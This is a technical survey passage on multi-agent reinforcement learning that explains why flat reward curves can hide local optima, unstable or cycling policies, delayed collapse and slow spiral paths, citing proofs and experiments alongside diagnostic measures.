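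The experiment matched the proof. Across 50 runs per method, agents with either kind of critic settled on u3 and earned 5, while a single controller that chose both actions always found the payoff of 11. Lyu and colleagues describe the result as a local optimum, but agent 2 could have earned 6 by switching to u2. It probably didn't switch because the agents had almost stopped trying other actions. Policy-gradient updates for an action become very small when an agent hardly ever chooses it, so the curve can flatten at a point that isn't a local optimum.

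Lyu and colleagues also prove that a centralised critic's updates vary at least as much as those of a separate critic. The centralised critic's estimates may still be easier to learn, and on most of their larger benchmarks they found no significant difference in performance between the two. Training with a centralised critic is therefore no reason to think that a plateau is the global optimum.

The critic can still help an experimenter check the controller. In the climbing game, it can learn that (u1, u1) gives a reward of 11 even while the agents receive 5. The experimenter could search the critic's estimates for joint actions that have higher values than the ones the agents choose, then test those actions directly. The test is essential because the critic may be badly wrong about combinations that the agents rarely try.

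### Proofs that gradient descent can fail

Ye, Li and colleagues (2022) prove in *Towards Global Optimality in Cooperative MARL with the Transformation And Distillation* that two families of algorithms can fail in this way, so the failures in the examples so far need not be due to unlucky settings.

The first family is multi-agent policy gradient, in which separate policies follow the slope of the shared return. Ye and colleagues prove that there are tasks in which a whole region of starting points leads to a suboptimal policy, provided that the learning rate is small enough. The region has a positive volume, so a random start can land in it. They illustrate this with a game in which two agents earn 10, 5 or 1 if they choose the same one of three actions, and −30 if they don't. Suppose that both now choose the action worth 5 and start to shift towards the one worth 10. If both choose the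 better action with probability x, their expected payoff is

75x² − 70x + 5

This is below 5 until x passes 14/15, or about 93%. A method that only accepts small improvements will never cross that gap.

The second family is value decomposition, which includes QMIX and VDN. These methods learn a value for each joint action, built from separate values for each agent's own action. They require that when each agent picks its own highest-valued action, the result is the joint action with the highest joint value. VDN adds the agents' values together. QMIX allows more complicated combinations, as long as a higher value for one agent never lowers the joint value. Under either restriction, some payoff tables cannot be represented correctly. Ye and colleagues show that even when a method can represent every payoff table, there are tasks and starting points from which gradient descent reaches a suboptimal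 policy, because the requirement on the agents' choices keeps it from reaching a better one.

These theorems prove that failures exist but not that they are common, and in many tasks the same algorithms find excellent policies. Still, for either family, the theorems rule out concluding that a controller is optimal just because the algorithm has converged.

Ye and colleagues address this by training the team as a single learner. The agents choose in a fixed order, and each sees the choices of those before it. In the climbing game, agent 1 might choose u1 first. Agent 2 can then pick the reply that earns 11, so agent 1 learns that u1 is worth 11 instead of an average. After training, separate policies learn to imitate the joint plan, so the agents no longer need to take turns.

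The whole procedure is guaranteed to find an optimal policy if the single-agent algorithm is. This guarantee covers tasks in which every agent sees the full state, because each can then work out what the others will do. When agents see only part of the state, separate policies may be unable to imitate the plan. The learning problem also grows quickly. With ten agents and five actions each, the last agent could face 5⁹, or nearly two million, combinations of earlier choices in every state. Ye and colleagues use neural networks to handle larger problems and report strong results on StarCraft battles and simulated football. These results don't extend the guarantee to those tasks.

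### When all agents share one policy

Researchers often train one policy and give a copy to every agent. This makes learning easier and lets them conclude more from a local optimum. *For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2022) proves that in teams whose members are interchangeable and share a payoff, if no small change to the common policy raises the return, no single agent can raise it by changing alone, however large its change.

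The proof works by contradiction. Suppose one agent could gain by choosing some action more often, and every agent shifts a tiny probability ε to that action. The chance that exactly one agent switches is roughly proportional to ε, while the chance that two or more switch is roughly proportional to ε². For a small enough ε, the gain from single switches outweighs any harm from multiple ones, so the shift raises the return and the policy can't have been a local optimum.

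This rules out some bad plateaus but leaves many others. In the game with payoffs 2 and 1, the agents are interchangeable and (0, 0) is a local optimum for a common policy. As the theorem implies, neither agent can improve on it alone, yet the team earns half of what it could.

Requiring agents to share a policy may also exclude the best solution. Emmons and colleagues describe two self-driving taxis and two groups of passengers, one who want to go home and another who want to go to work. The taxis earn 2 if they serve different groups and 1 if they serve the same group. If they have identical policies and nothing to tell them apart, the best they can do is each toss a coin, which earns 1.5 on average. They would earn 2 if one always went home and the other always went to work. Neither taxi can improve on 1.5 by changing its policy alone, because any choice earns 1.5 on average with a partner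 that tosses a coin. The landmark robots start in different places, so they can use their positions to divide the work even if they share a policy.

If a policy is locally optimal when all agents must share it, it remains so once the agents can act differently only if it involves no randomness, apart from certain special cases. Emmons and colleagues measured how often shared policies fail this condition in small games with random payoffs. Depending on the size of the game, the best shared policy they found involved randomness in 36% to 60% of cases, so a small coordinated change that treated the agents differently would have improved it.

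The result implies that training one agent further while the others are frozen can't distinguish a good local optimum from a bad one. After training with a common policy, this test will find no improvement at any true local optimum, because any improvement requires at least two agents to change together.

The theorem assumes that the policy is at a local optimum, though a slightly weaker version holds if the policy is only close to one. A flat curve doesn't establish either condition. The proof also doesn't directly cover agents that choose from a continuous range, such as steering angles, using the bell-shaped distributions common in robotics. Those distributions can't move a little probability onto one action and leave the rest in proportion, which the proof requires.

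### Newer remedies and their conditions

*Finite-Sample Convergence in Networked Average Reward MARL* proposes to remove bad local optima by adding a bonus proportional to the entropy of each agent's policy, which is largest when all actions are equally likely. A strong enough bonus turns an objective with several local optima into one with a single optimum, and the paper proves that learning then approaches that optimum from any starting point in the region the paper considers.

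The proof requires the bonus to outweigh the largest upward curvature of the return, every action to keep at least some minimum probability, and one agent's influence on another to fade with distance in the network. Even then, the method approaches the optimum only to within errors caused by the critic's approximations. That optimum is for the return plus the bonus, and it may be some distance from the optimum for the return alone.

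The game with the payoffs 2 and 1 shows what this costs. With a weight of ι on the bonus, the agents maximise

1 − p − q + 3pq + ι[h(p) + h(q)], where h(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

This function curves downward everywhere if ι is above 0.75. Just above that weight, the single peak is at p = q ≈ 0.91, where the return is about 1.66. The agents avoid the plateau at 1 but get a sixth less than the best return. A weaker bonus of ι = 0.33 also removes the bad peak, and the remaining peak has a return of about 1.99. At ι = 0.1, the bad peak is still there. The condition in the proof is sufficient but stricter than necessary in this game. In a large task, nobody knows in advance which weight will work. An experimenter can start with a strong bonus and reduce it gradually, but the theorem covers only a fixed weight.

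In *Beyond Monotonicity* (2026), Hu, Cui and colleagues removed QMIX's restriction on how the agents' values combine. In a game where the best joint action earns 12 and a mismatch earns −12, standard QMIX chose a joint action worth 0, while the unrestricted version found the best one. In a second game, QMIX reached 10 and the unrestricted version again reached 12. The unrestricted version also won more often than three established methods on StarCraft maps and in football scenarios, with five runs per method. For these larger tasks, Hu and colleagues also changed how the agents learn from later rewards and added a bonus for visiting unfamiliar states, so the gain may not come from removing the restriction alone.

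They offer a theorem to explain the improvement. It applies to a single-state game with one best joint action, known payoffs and agents that nearly always choose the action they currently rate highest. Under these conditions, they argue, solutions that fit the payoffs perfectly but lead the agents to the wrong actions are unstable, so learning will leave them. The argument doesn't hold as written, so the experiments are better evidence for the method than the proof. The method minimises a weighted sum of squared errors, which can never be negative. A solution that fits every payoff perfectly has zero error, so it is a minimum and not the unstable saddle point that the theorem describes.

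In the football results, the unrestricted method improved slowly at first, then rose sharply and overtook the others. A researcher who had stopped training during the slow phase and compared the curves would have picked the wrong algorithm.

### What restarts can reveal

The simplest way to look for a better solution is to train again from a new seed. If two runs level off at clearly different returns, we can conclude without any theory or upper bound that the lower one is suboptimal, because the higher run produced an allowed controller that does better.

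Emmons and colleagues compared single runs with the best of ten in small games with random payoffs and in coordination games. Depending on the kind of game, a single run found the best known solution in 24% to 93% of attempts, while the best of ten runs found it at least 87% of the time. Restarts are therefore an easy way to improve the solution as well as to test for local optima.

Agreement between runs is much weaker evidence. If five runs all end at the same return, as many as 45% of runs could plausibly end higher, by the same calculation that applies to failed runs. If only one run in ten finds the better solution, an experimenter needs 29 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

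Even that calculation assumes that a new seed gives the agents a real chance of reaching a different solution. Neural-network policies often start with nearly equal probabilities for all actions, whatever the seed. In the climbing game, equal probabilities lead both agents to favour u3, so they tend to make the same mistake with each new seed. This may be why four algorithms scored 175 every time.

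Deliberately varying the starting policies is more informative. If both agents in the climbing game begin by choosing u1 70% of the time and divide the rest evenly, each finds u1 the best action from the first update and the team can reach 11. In a larger task, the experimenter could start from policies trained with different partners, or from a hand-written plan. A better result from any of these starts shows that the old plateau was suboptimal. Otherwise, the plateau may be optimal, or all the starts may have missed the same better solution. Emmons and colleagues faced this problem even in games with at most five players and five actions each. They had no independent calculation of the optimum, so their "best known solution" was the best of 20 attempts.

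## When the curve is steady but the policies are not

A reward curve can flatten because the agents have settled at a local optimum, but it can also flatten while their policies are still changing. Many joint policies earn the same return, and averaging can hide rises and falls that cancel out. If the agents keep learning in deployment, any of those changes may eventually lower the return. A frozen copy of the controller may behave differently from the policies that produced the plateau.

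### A hundred agents that seemed to have settled

*Why Global Performance is a Poor Metric for Verifying Convergence* (Abdallah, 2009) simulates 100 agents that share tasks on a 10 by 10 grid. New tasks arrive at the 16 agents in the centre. An agent can put a task in its own queue or forward it to a neighbour, which takes two time units. Tasks arrive five times as fast as a single agent can complete them, so the agents have to learn to spread the work. No agent sees the whole grid. When a task is completed, each agent that handled it learns only how much time has passed since it received the task. The goal is to minimise the average service time, which includes travel, waiting and execution.

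Abdallah compared two algorithms that use gradient ascent to raise each agent's own expected reward. Weighted Policy Learner (WPL) makes smaller changes to an action's probability as that probability approaches 0 or 1. GIGA-WoLF (WoLF stands for "win or learn fast") keeps a second policy that changes more slowly, and pulls the main policy part of the way towards it.

In a run of 200,000 time steps, service time settled quickly under WPL and after about 75,000 steps under GIGA-WoLF. By the usual standard, both had converged. Abdallah then looked at the policies themselves and measured their entropy. For an agent x that deals with neighbour y with probability π_x(y), it is

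H(π_x) = −Σ_y π_x(y) log₂ π_x(y)

An agent that chooses evenly among four neighbours has an entropy of 2 bits. If it picks one neighbour 97% of the time and each of the others 1% of the time, its entropy is about 0.24 bits. If it always picks the same one, its entropy is 0.

At step 200,000, the average policy entropy of the 100 agents was steady under WPL but still falling under GIGA-WoLF. The GIGA-WoLF agents' choices were becoming less random, although service time had not changed for over 100,000 steps. Abdallah reran the simulation for 600,000 steps. After about 250,000 steps, service time under GIGA-WoLF slowly began to worsen, and entropy kept falling. Both stayed level under WPL.

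Abdallah left the cause open, but delayed feedback may be part of it. An agent that sends nearly everything to one neighbour can overload that neighbour long before it gets feedback that its tasks are taking longer, while a more random agent spreads the load.

Researchers still rely on return curves in this way, as Leitão Filho and colleagues did in their study of the oil dispute.

### What entropy can and cannot show

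Entropy gave an early warning on the grid because the agents were steadily becoming less random, but it cannot show whether that change is good or bad. In the earlier game with payoffs 2 and 1, both runs ended with an entropy of 0, though one team earned twice as much as the other. Falling entropy is normal in successful training. It becomes informative when performance is flat, because the agents are then still changing in a way the reward does not yet reflect.

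A sharp fall in entropy is more worrying. *Deep Research* (2025), a survey of language-model agents, describes a training failure called the "Echo Trap", in which a model stops exploring and repeats cautious outputs that earn quick rewards. Entropy and the variation in reward then drop together, so the reward curve can look more settled just as training is going wrong.

Steady entropy does not prove that the policies are steady. If a player's policy in rock-paper-scissors moves in a small circle around even odds, with the probability of each action swinging between 25% and 41%, its entropy stays between 1.562 and 1.564 bits. Averaging entropy over many agents can hide even more change, because some agents may become more random while others become less so.

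A more direct check is to save the policies at two times and compare their action probabilities on the same set of observations. For one observation, the share of probability that has moved is

½ Σ_a |π_t(a) − π_{t+k}(a)|

This measure is 0 if the two policies are identical and 1 if they never choose the same action. For policies on opposite sides of the small circle, it is about 0.15. The experimenter should compare several pairs of checkpoints, because a policy that has gone all the way round the circle between two checkpoints will look unchanged.

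If only the agents' actions are recorded, a statistical test can check them for drift. Papadopoulos and Psannis (2026), in *Non-Stationarity Breaks Permutation Surrogates in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, applied the KPSS test to agents that repeatedly chose between two actions for 12,000 rounds. They left out the first two thirds of each run, when the agents were still reducing their exploration. In a social dilemma with one learning agent, the test found no significant drift in 96% of the action records. With four learners in the same game, the figure was 44%, and in a coordination game it was 57%. The exploration schedule was nearly complete in all three cases, so much of the remaining drift probably came from the agents' reactions to one another.

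Drift can also make other evidence about teamwork misleading. Papadopoulos and Psannis used a common measure of influence, which tests whether one agent's past actions help predict another's. They applied it to pairs of agents from separate runs, which could not have affected each other. When they included early training, the test indicated influence in at least 99.95% of pairs, because both agents' policies had changed over time.

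Even a policy that has stopped changing may be poor. Han and colleagues describe a traffic controller that kept holding its speed or accelerating when it should have done something else, and it agreed with a planning program only a third of the time.

### Why learning can go round in circles

Policies can keep changing forever, even without noise. *Addressing Rotational Learning Dynamics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Sidahmed and Chavdarova, 2024) illustrates this with a game in which one player chooses a number x to minimize the product xy, and the other chooses y to maximize it. The equilibrium is x = y = 0, where neither player can gain by changing their number alone.

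Suppose both players follow their own slope at the same time, with step size η:

x_{t+1} = x_t − ηy_t
y_{t+1} = y_t + ηx_t

If both numbers are positive, the first player lowers x until it is negative. The second player then gains by making y negative too, so the first player turns round and raises x, and so on. The pair (x, y) circles the equilibrium. The circle also widens, because squaring and adding the two equations gives

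x²_{t+1} + y²_{t+1} = (1 + η²)(x²_t + y²_t)

With η = 0.1, each step multiplies the squared distance from equilibrium by 1.01. After 1,000 steps, the distance itself has grown by a factor of 1.01^500, or about 145. A smaller step size only slows this growth. With η = 0.001, one full circle takes about 6,283 steps and increases the distance by 0.3%.

A reward curve may show none of this. The players' rewards always add up to zero, so a plot of their average is flat from the first step. With a small step size, each player's reward swings between positive and negative but averages almost exactly zero, the equilibrium reward, over a full circle. A moving average over one or more full circles would therefore make the players seem to have reached equilibrium, even though they never get any closer to it.

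The extragradient method, which Korpelevich proposed in 1976, fixes this by looking one step ahead. Each player first makes a trial step, works out the slopes at the new point, and then goes back and applies those slopes from the original position:

x_{t+1} = x_t − η(y_t + ηx_t)
y_{t+1} = y_t + η(x_t − ηy_t)

Each step now multiplies the squared distance by 1 − η² + η⁴, which is 0.9901 for η = 0.1. After 1,000 steps, the distance has shrunk to 0.9901^500, or about 0.7% of its starting value. The path is still a spiral, but it leads inwards. (It is a spiral in the space of policies, so it has nothing to do with whether a robot drives in a straight line.)

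Sidahmed and Chavdarova found that extragradient helped only a little when the players were neural networks. Lookahead, which periodically moves the parameters of all the networks part of the way back towards a saved copy, worked better. If the saved and current parameters lie on a circle, a point between them lies inside it, so repeated averaging pulls the players towards the centre.

Circling needs some conflict between the learners' goals. If all the agents follow the exact slope of one shared return in small enough steps, the return rises at every step, so they can never come back to where they started. Real teams often don't meet these conditions. The agents on Abdallah's grid each minimised their own waiting time, and the default version of *Simple Spread* penalises robots individually for collisions. Actor-critic training adds another source of circling, even with a single agent, because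 the actor and critic keep adjusting to each other.

### Average reward in a contest

The problem is most severe in zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss. Researchers often train agents for these games by self-play, against each other or copies of themselves. Two evenly matched players average about zero reward whether they play well or badly.

Sidahmed and Chavdarova show this with rock-paper-scissors, where the only equilibrium is to choose each action a third of the time. They trained pairs of agents for 60,000 episodes of 25 rounds. With a standard method, the rewards settled at the expected value, but the agents had learned to keep playing the same action and tie. With lookahead, the agents came closer to the equilibrium, mixing all three actions in nearly the right proportions, even though their rewards had not settled by the end of training.

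They also tried using the size of the gradient as a sign of convergence. This would work perfectly in the xy game, where the length of the gradient equals the distance from equilibrium. In the trained networks, it didn't clearly show whether either method had converged, possibly because updates shrink for actions that an agent rarely chooses, as in the climbing game.

A better measure asks what a strong opponent could do. The exploitability of a fixed policy π_1 is

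e(π_1) = max over π_2 of J_2(π_1, π_2) − v_2

where J_2 is the opponent's return and v_2 is what the opponent would get if both sides played perfectly. In rock-paper-scissors, with 1 point for a win and −1 for a loss, v_2 is 0. Against a player who chooses rock, paper and scissors with probabilities r, p and s, an opponent gains r − s per round by always playing paper, p − r with scissors and s − p with rock. Exploitability is the largest of the three.

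| Probabilities of rock, paper, scissors | Average reward against a copy of itself | Entropy (bits) | Exploitability per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1/2, 1/2, 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 | 0 | 1.5 | 0.25 |
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 0 | 1.58 | 0 |

A player who always chooses rock would lose all 25 rounds of an episode to an opponent who always chooses paper, while no opponent can do better than break even on average against the uniform policy. Yet the reward column is the same for all four policies. Ranking them by entropy happens to give the correct order here because the equilibrium is the most random policy possible. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, where each player should always defect, the same method would rank the equilibrium last.

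In a large game, nobody can calculate the best opponent for a policy exactly, so researchers usually freeze the policy and train a new opponent against it. That opponent's gain is a lower bound on the policy's exploitability. A large gain therefore proves that the policy is weak, but a small gain may only mean that the opponent was poorly trained.

Matching agents from different training methods against each other is a test that takes less computation. In one of Sidahmed and Chavdarova's team contests, attackers trained with the standard method averaged 2.99 points against defenders trained the same way, but 2.14 against defenders trained with lookahead. Attackers trained with lookahead averaged 5.44 against lookahead defenders and 7.41 against standard ones. These matches show which method produced stronger agents, but not how far either is from equilibrium. For another contest, Sidahmed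 and Chavdarova treat a win rate close to 50% as a sign of equilibrium. This measure has the same weakness as a reward of zero, because two bad teams can also each win half the time.

*Empirically Evaluating Multiagent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Lipson and Leyton-Brown, 2006) tested six algorithms on 2,400 two-player games, most of them not zero-sum. Each match lasted 100,000 rounds, and only the last 10,000 counted toward the results. The paper found no relationship between earning a large reward and converging to a Nash equilibrium. Because many games have more than one equilibrium, two pairs of players could each reach one and earn very different amounts.

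They also measured regret, which is how much more a player would have earned by sticking to the best single action, given what the opponent did. Two players who always choose rock each have a regret of 1 per round, while two who mix evenly have a regret of about 0. They also measured the "incentive to deviate", which compares each action with the best reply to what the opponent has just done. This is less useful here because a reply chosen in hindsight can beat even a random opponent, so the measure averages 1 per round in both cases.

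GIGA-WoLF had the lowest regret of the six algorithms in these small games, but three years later it deteriorated on Abdallah's grid. Good results in two-player games are therefore weak evidence of how an algorithm will perform in a network of a hundred agents.

For a team with a shared reward, the nearest equivalent of exploitability is the most one agent could raise the return by changing its policy while the others keep theirs. If this gain is above zero, further learning may change the team's policies. If it is zero, the team can still be in a poor equilibrium, as in the climbing game.

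### Measuring the motion itself

In December 2025, Rudd-Jones, Pérez-Ortiz and Musolesi (2025), in *An Agent-Centric Dynamical Systems Perspective on Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, proposed to study training with tools that physicists use for weather and pendulums. They treat the parameters of all the agents as one point that moves with every update, discard the early part of the run, and then describe the path in four ways:

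- **Spread.** They record how widely the parameters vary and summarise this in one number. A small spread suggests that learning has stopped near a fixed point.
- **Lyapunov exponent.** This is the rate at which two nearly identical paths separate. If their distance is d_0 at first and d_h after h updates, the exponent is the long-run value of (1/h) ln(d_h/d_0). A negative exponent means that the paths come together, one near zero suggests a cycle, and a positive one suggests chaos.
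- **Recurrence plot.** This marks every pair of times at which the parameters were almost the same. Regular diagonal lines indicate a repeating path.
- **Correlation dimension.** This is close to 0 for a single point, 1 for a loop, and usually a fraction above 1 for a chaotic path.

They tested these measures on agents that each trained their own neural network, with eight seeds per game. The results for three of the five tasks follow.

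| Task | Spread | Lyapunov exponent | Correlation dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 0.10 | about 0 | 0.44 |
| Matching Pennies | 2.35 | 0.039 | 1.15 |
| Simple Spread | 0.96 | about 0 | 0.44 |

Matching Pennies is a zero-sum game in which one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ. The large spread and the dimension near 1 are consistent with the two players' policies moving in a loop as each responds to the other. The exponent of 0.039 fits less well, because it implies that a small gap between two paths would double about every 18 steps. By Rudd-Jones and colleagues' guide, that is a sign of chaos, yet they describe the behaviour as cyclical. Noise in the updates can also push nearby paths apart, so a small positive estimate is hard to interpret.

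*Simple Spread*, the task with three robots and three landmarks, is more relevant to teams. Rudd-Jones and colleagues conclude that the robots' joint policy does not settle at a fixed point but forms a quasi-cycle, an irregular oscillation sustained by noise. This is possible, but their measurements don't establish it, because the exponent and the dimension are almost the same as in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where the researchers report a fixed point. The main difference is the spread, which also depends on the number and scale of the parameters, so it isn't directly comparable between a tiny game and a larger task. A neural network's parameters can also change without affecting what the robots do. Running the same analysis on action probabilities for a fixed set of observations would avoid that problem.

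Rudd-Jones and colleagues acknowledge that they offer no formal guarantees and that their estimates depend on how much of the run they discard and how they compress large networks into a few dimensions. A Lyapunov exponent estimated from data is therefore much weaker evidence than a Lyapunov function, which mathematicians use to prove that a system is stable.

Stability can also be the wrong goal. When Rudd-Jones and colleagues removed all exploration at the end of training in Matching Pennies, the agents settled at a fixed point. Agents of this type always choose the action they rate highest, so a settled agent shows the same side of the coin every time, and its opponent could win every round.

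### Does it matter if the team performs well?

Abdallah anticipated the objection that only overall performance matters in a cooperative team. This is sometimes right. If the landmark robots keep changing which of them goes to which landmark, but always cover all three equally quickly, the changes do no harm.

Hussain, Belardinelli and Piliouras (2023), in *Asymptotic Convergence and Performance of Multi-Agent Q-learning Dynamics*, give the reply more support. They study games in which each agent's payoff is the sum of its payoffs from separate two-player games with its neighbours. They prove that agents who never settle will, in the long run, earn at least as much in total as they would at the equilibrium if their total regret per round shrinks to zero and their policies, averaged over time, approach the equilibrium. In 35 random games with five or seven players, total payoff usually fell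 as the researchers added exploration to make the agents settle.

The guarantee has limits, some of them noted in the paper. It covers the sum of all agents' returns, so one agent may lose throughout. It covers the long-run average, so there may be times when every agent does worse than at equilibrium. The comparison is with an equilibrium, whose total return may be far below the best possible. In a zero-sum game, the total is always zero, so the theorem adds nothing.

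It also does not apply to a snapshot. In the xy game with very small steps, the average position over a full circle is the equilibrium, but every position on the circle is equally far from it. Someone who stops training and deploys the latest policies gets one of those positions. Combining policies from different snapshots is risky even if the team performs well throughout training. If the landmark robots swap targets between two software updates, a robot that missed the second update may head for the same landmark as another.

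The reply fails for Abdallah's grid even if only performance matters, because performance there eventually got worse. The policies were visibly unstable before the decline, which was a reason to expect trouble.

### How long must a curve stay flat?

Abdallah ended by asking how long performance must be stable before we can conclude that the algorithm is stable, and knew of no theory that answered the question. In the grid, service time settled after 75,000 steps and stayed level for another 175,000 before it got worse, so even twice the settling time is not long enough.

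Much longer delays are possible in much simpler settings. Goll, Heitzig and Barfuss (2025), in *Deterministic Model of Incremental Multi-Agent Boltzmann Q-Learning*, studied two agents playing a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Each earns 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, that agent earns 5 and the other 0. In one run, the agents started with cooperation probabilities of 0.9 and 0.7. Within a few hundred steps they seemed to have settled on mutual cooperation, where they stayed for about two million steps before cooperation collapsed. After another long, lopsided phase, they began to oscillate and never stopped. From a different starting point, the oscillation began after about 70,000 steps.

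This happens because an agent using ordinary Q-learning estimates the value of each action but updates only the estimate for the action it has just taken. An agent that almost always cooperates rarely updates its estimate for defection, so that estimate can stay much too low for a very long time. Each defection raises the estimate a little, until defection looks better than cooperation and the agent's behaviour changes abruptly.

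The policies barely moved for most of those two million steps, so measuring policy change over that period would not have revealed the problem. Testing whether an agent could gain by switching would have exposed it immediately, because defecting against a cooperative partner earns 5 instead of 3.

How well the plateau predicts later reward depends on whether the agents keep learning. If training had stopped during the cooperative phase, the agents would have kept earning a combined reward of about 6 per round. In the lopsided phase that followed, one agent almost always defected and the other cooperated about 27% of the time, which gives a combined reward of only about 2.8 per round.

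Whether the agents' policies settle also depends on the settings, but there is no simple rule for choosing them. In Goll and colleagues' game, the agents oscillated when the discount factor was above about 0.75 and settled when it was lower. Rudd-Jones and colleagues found the opposite in Matching Pennies, where raising the discount factor towards 1 suppressed the cycles.

Theory can sometimes replace waiting, at a price. Hussain and colleagues prove that agents in any game will settle at a unique equilibrium if they explore enough. In their model, the agents choose each action with a probability proportional to exp(r/T), where r is its expected reward and a higher T means more exploration. With N agents, it is sufficient that

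T > δ(N − 1)

where δ is the most that one agent can change another's reward for a given action by switching its own. In the climbing game, a partner's switch can turn a payoff of 11 into −30, so δ is 41 and T has to exceed 41. At that level, the agents choose almost at random and average about −2.5 per round, in a game where the best payoff is 11. The curve is certain to flatten, but at a terrible value.

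The proof also relies on a smoothed model in which agents update the values of all their actions together. Goll and colleagues show that models of this kind can badly mispredict how ordinary Q-learning behaves. In their Prisoner's Dilemma, the smoothed model converges within a few hundred steps under the same parameter settings that make the real algorithm oscillate forever.

An experimenter can test a frozen copy of a controller that will not learn any more, without having to decide how long to wait. If the agents will keep learning in use, the most relevant test is several independent runs in which they learn for as long as they will be in service.

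When runs of that length take too much compute, a shorter test can at least detect a fragile plateau. *Moments Matter* (2026) describes one for single agents. The test repeatedly starts from the same saved policy, applies further learning updates, and records the resulting return, which gives a distribution of returns. Two policies with the same current return may have very different distributions, and a long tail of low returns means that an unlucky update could ruin the controller. The test covers only the updates it applies, so it would probably have missed a collapse two million steps away.

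## When agents approach the target slowly or in a spiral

Even after their policies have stopped changing, agents may drift, circle or wander on the way to their targets. The wasted time barely affects a common type of reward.

### Why progress rewards barely register a detour

Designers often reward a robot for every metre by which it gets closer to its target. If d_t is the distance to the target at step t, the reward for that step is d_t − d_{t+1}. Over an episode of T steps, the distances in between cancel out:

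(d_0 − d_1) + (d_1 − d_2) + … + (d_{T−1} − d_T) = d_0 − d_T

The undiscounted return therefore depends only on where the robot starts and where it ends up.

Suppose a robot starts 10 m from its target and moves at 1 m/s. If it heads straight there, it arrives after 10 s. If it always heads 60° to one side of the target, it follows a spiral and gets closer by only cos 60° = 0.5 m each second, so it arrives after 20 s, having travelled 20 m. Both paths give a reward of 10, the most any path from that starting point can give, so the spiral is globally optimal for this reward as written.

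Discounting separates the two paths slightly. With one reward per second and a discount factor of 0.99 per second, the returns are:

- straight: (1 − 0.99¹⁰) / 0.01 ≈ 9.56
- spiral: 0.5 × (1 − 0.99²⁰) / 0.01 ≈ 9.10

The spiral earns 5% less for a path twice as long. The table adds two wider spirals.

| Angle off the target line | Path length and time | Undiscounted return | Discounted return | Undiscounted return if the episode ends at 15 s |
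|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 10 m, 10 s | 10 | 9.56 | 10 |
| 60° | 20 m, 20 s | 10 | 9.10 | 7.5 |
| 75.5° | 40 m, 40 s | 10 | 8.28 | 3.75 |
| 84.3° | 100 m, 100 s | 10 | 6.34 | 1.5 |

A 5% difference is easy to miss on a reward curve. If starting distances vary between episodes with a standard deviation of 3 m, an average over 100 episodes has a standard error of about 0.3, while the gap between the two paths is 0.46. Testing both controllers from the same starting positions would remove most of this noise, but the experimenter needs a direct controller to compare against.

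A time limit makes the gap much larger. After 15 s, the robot on the 60° spiral is still 2.5 m from the target and has earned 7.5. Readers can't tell the reason for the low reward from the curve alone, because a controller that drives straight to the target in three quarters of episodes and never moves in the rest also averages 7.5.

Heavier discounting also widens the gap. Many programs apply the discount per decision rather than per second. If the robot makes ten decisions a second, a factor of 0.99 per decision gives returns of 6.34 and 4.33, a difference of 32%. But a reward 30 s away then counts for only 5% of its undiscounted value, so the robot gains little return from a long detour even when it needs one.

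### Rewards that count time

Other rewards distinguish the two paths more clearly. These are the undiscounted returns:

| Reward | Straight path | 60° spiral |
|---|---|---|
| 1 per metre of progress | 10 | 10 |
| The same, minus 0.01 per second | 9.9 | 9.8 |
| −1 per second until arrival | −10 | −20 |
| Minus the current distance, added up over time | −50 | −100 |

*Simple Spread* uses a reward of the last type, so a slow approach by the landmark robots would lower their return. *GAMBIT* (2026), a method for planning the paths of many robots, penalises each robot at every step until it reaches its goal, so the total penalty grows with the sum of the robots' arrival times.

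Penalising distance can discourage detours that robots need to make. In *Model-based Reinforcement Learning for Decentralized Multiagent Rendezvous* (2020), robots choose where to meet by simulating their future paths. An early version of the reward added up the distances between them along the whole simulated path. This led the robots to choose poor meeting points, because among obstacles they sometimes have to move apart before they can meet. The final version counts only the distances at the end of the path, so it doesn't penalise detours along the way, whether they are useful or not.

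*Sensor to Pixels* (Koifman, Iceland and colleagues, 2026) combines a progress reward with a small time penalty. The agents sense only the direction of nearby neighbours and have to gather in a small area without splitting up. At each step, every agent's reward is 0.1 times the reduction in the swarm's radius, minus 0.01 for time and 0.5 for each neighbour that moves out of range.

Suppose the radius has to shrink by 100. The progress reward adds up to 10 however long this takes. If the radius shrinks by 0.5 per step, which is the length of one agent's step, gathering takes 200 steps and the step penalty reduces the return to 8. At half that speed, gathering takes 400 steps and the return is 6. Without the penalty, both returns would be 10.

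The discount factor of 0.95 per step favours speed even more. Rewards more than 60 steps ahead hardly count, so the two returns fall to about 0.8 and 0.3. Discounting may also explain why the agents stopped moving when Koifman and colleagues doubled the penalty for a lost neighbour to 1. An agent that stands still forever receives a total discounted penalty of only 0.01/0.05 = 0.2, while losing one neighbour early on would cancel the 0.8 it could earn by gathering at full speed.

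Koifman and colleagues judged their checkpoints by how often and how quickly the swarm gathered from 40 fixed starting arrangements. Measuring both revealed a trade-off that a single return would have hidden. In later tests with 20 agents, a policy trained only on swarms of 10 took 383 steps on average to gather the swarm and succeeded 95.4% of the time. A policy trained further on swarms of 20 took 506 steps but always succeeded.

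### Oscillation, loops and wandering

The progress reward in the spiral example subtracts the reward a robot got for approaching the target if it moves away again. Without that subtraction, a robot could keep collecting reward by approaching and retreating repeatedly. Huang, Keldenich and colleagues (2024), in *Targeted Drug Delivery*, trained one controller to gather a swarm of particles in a maze by pushing them all in the same direction at once. They realised that if they rewarded every reduction in the swarm's diameter, the controller might learn to make the swarm grow and shrink repeatedly, so they rewarded it only when the diameter reached a new minimum.

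Repetition then earns nothing, but a slow controller can still collect the full progress reward. Huang and colleagues therefore added a penalty for each movement. They scaled the rewards so that progress could add at most 2 to the score and movement penalties could subtract at most 1. In their largest maze, which had a limit of 3,500 movements, gathering the swarm in 700 movements would score 1.8, and gathering it in 1,400 would score 1.6.

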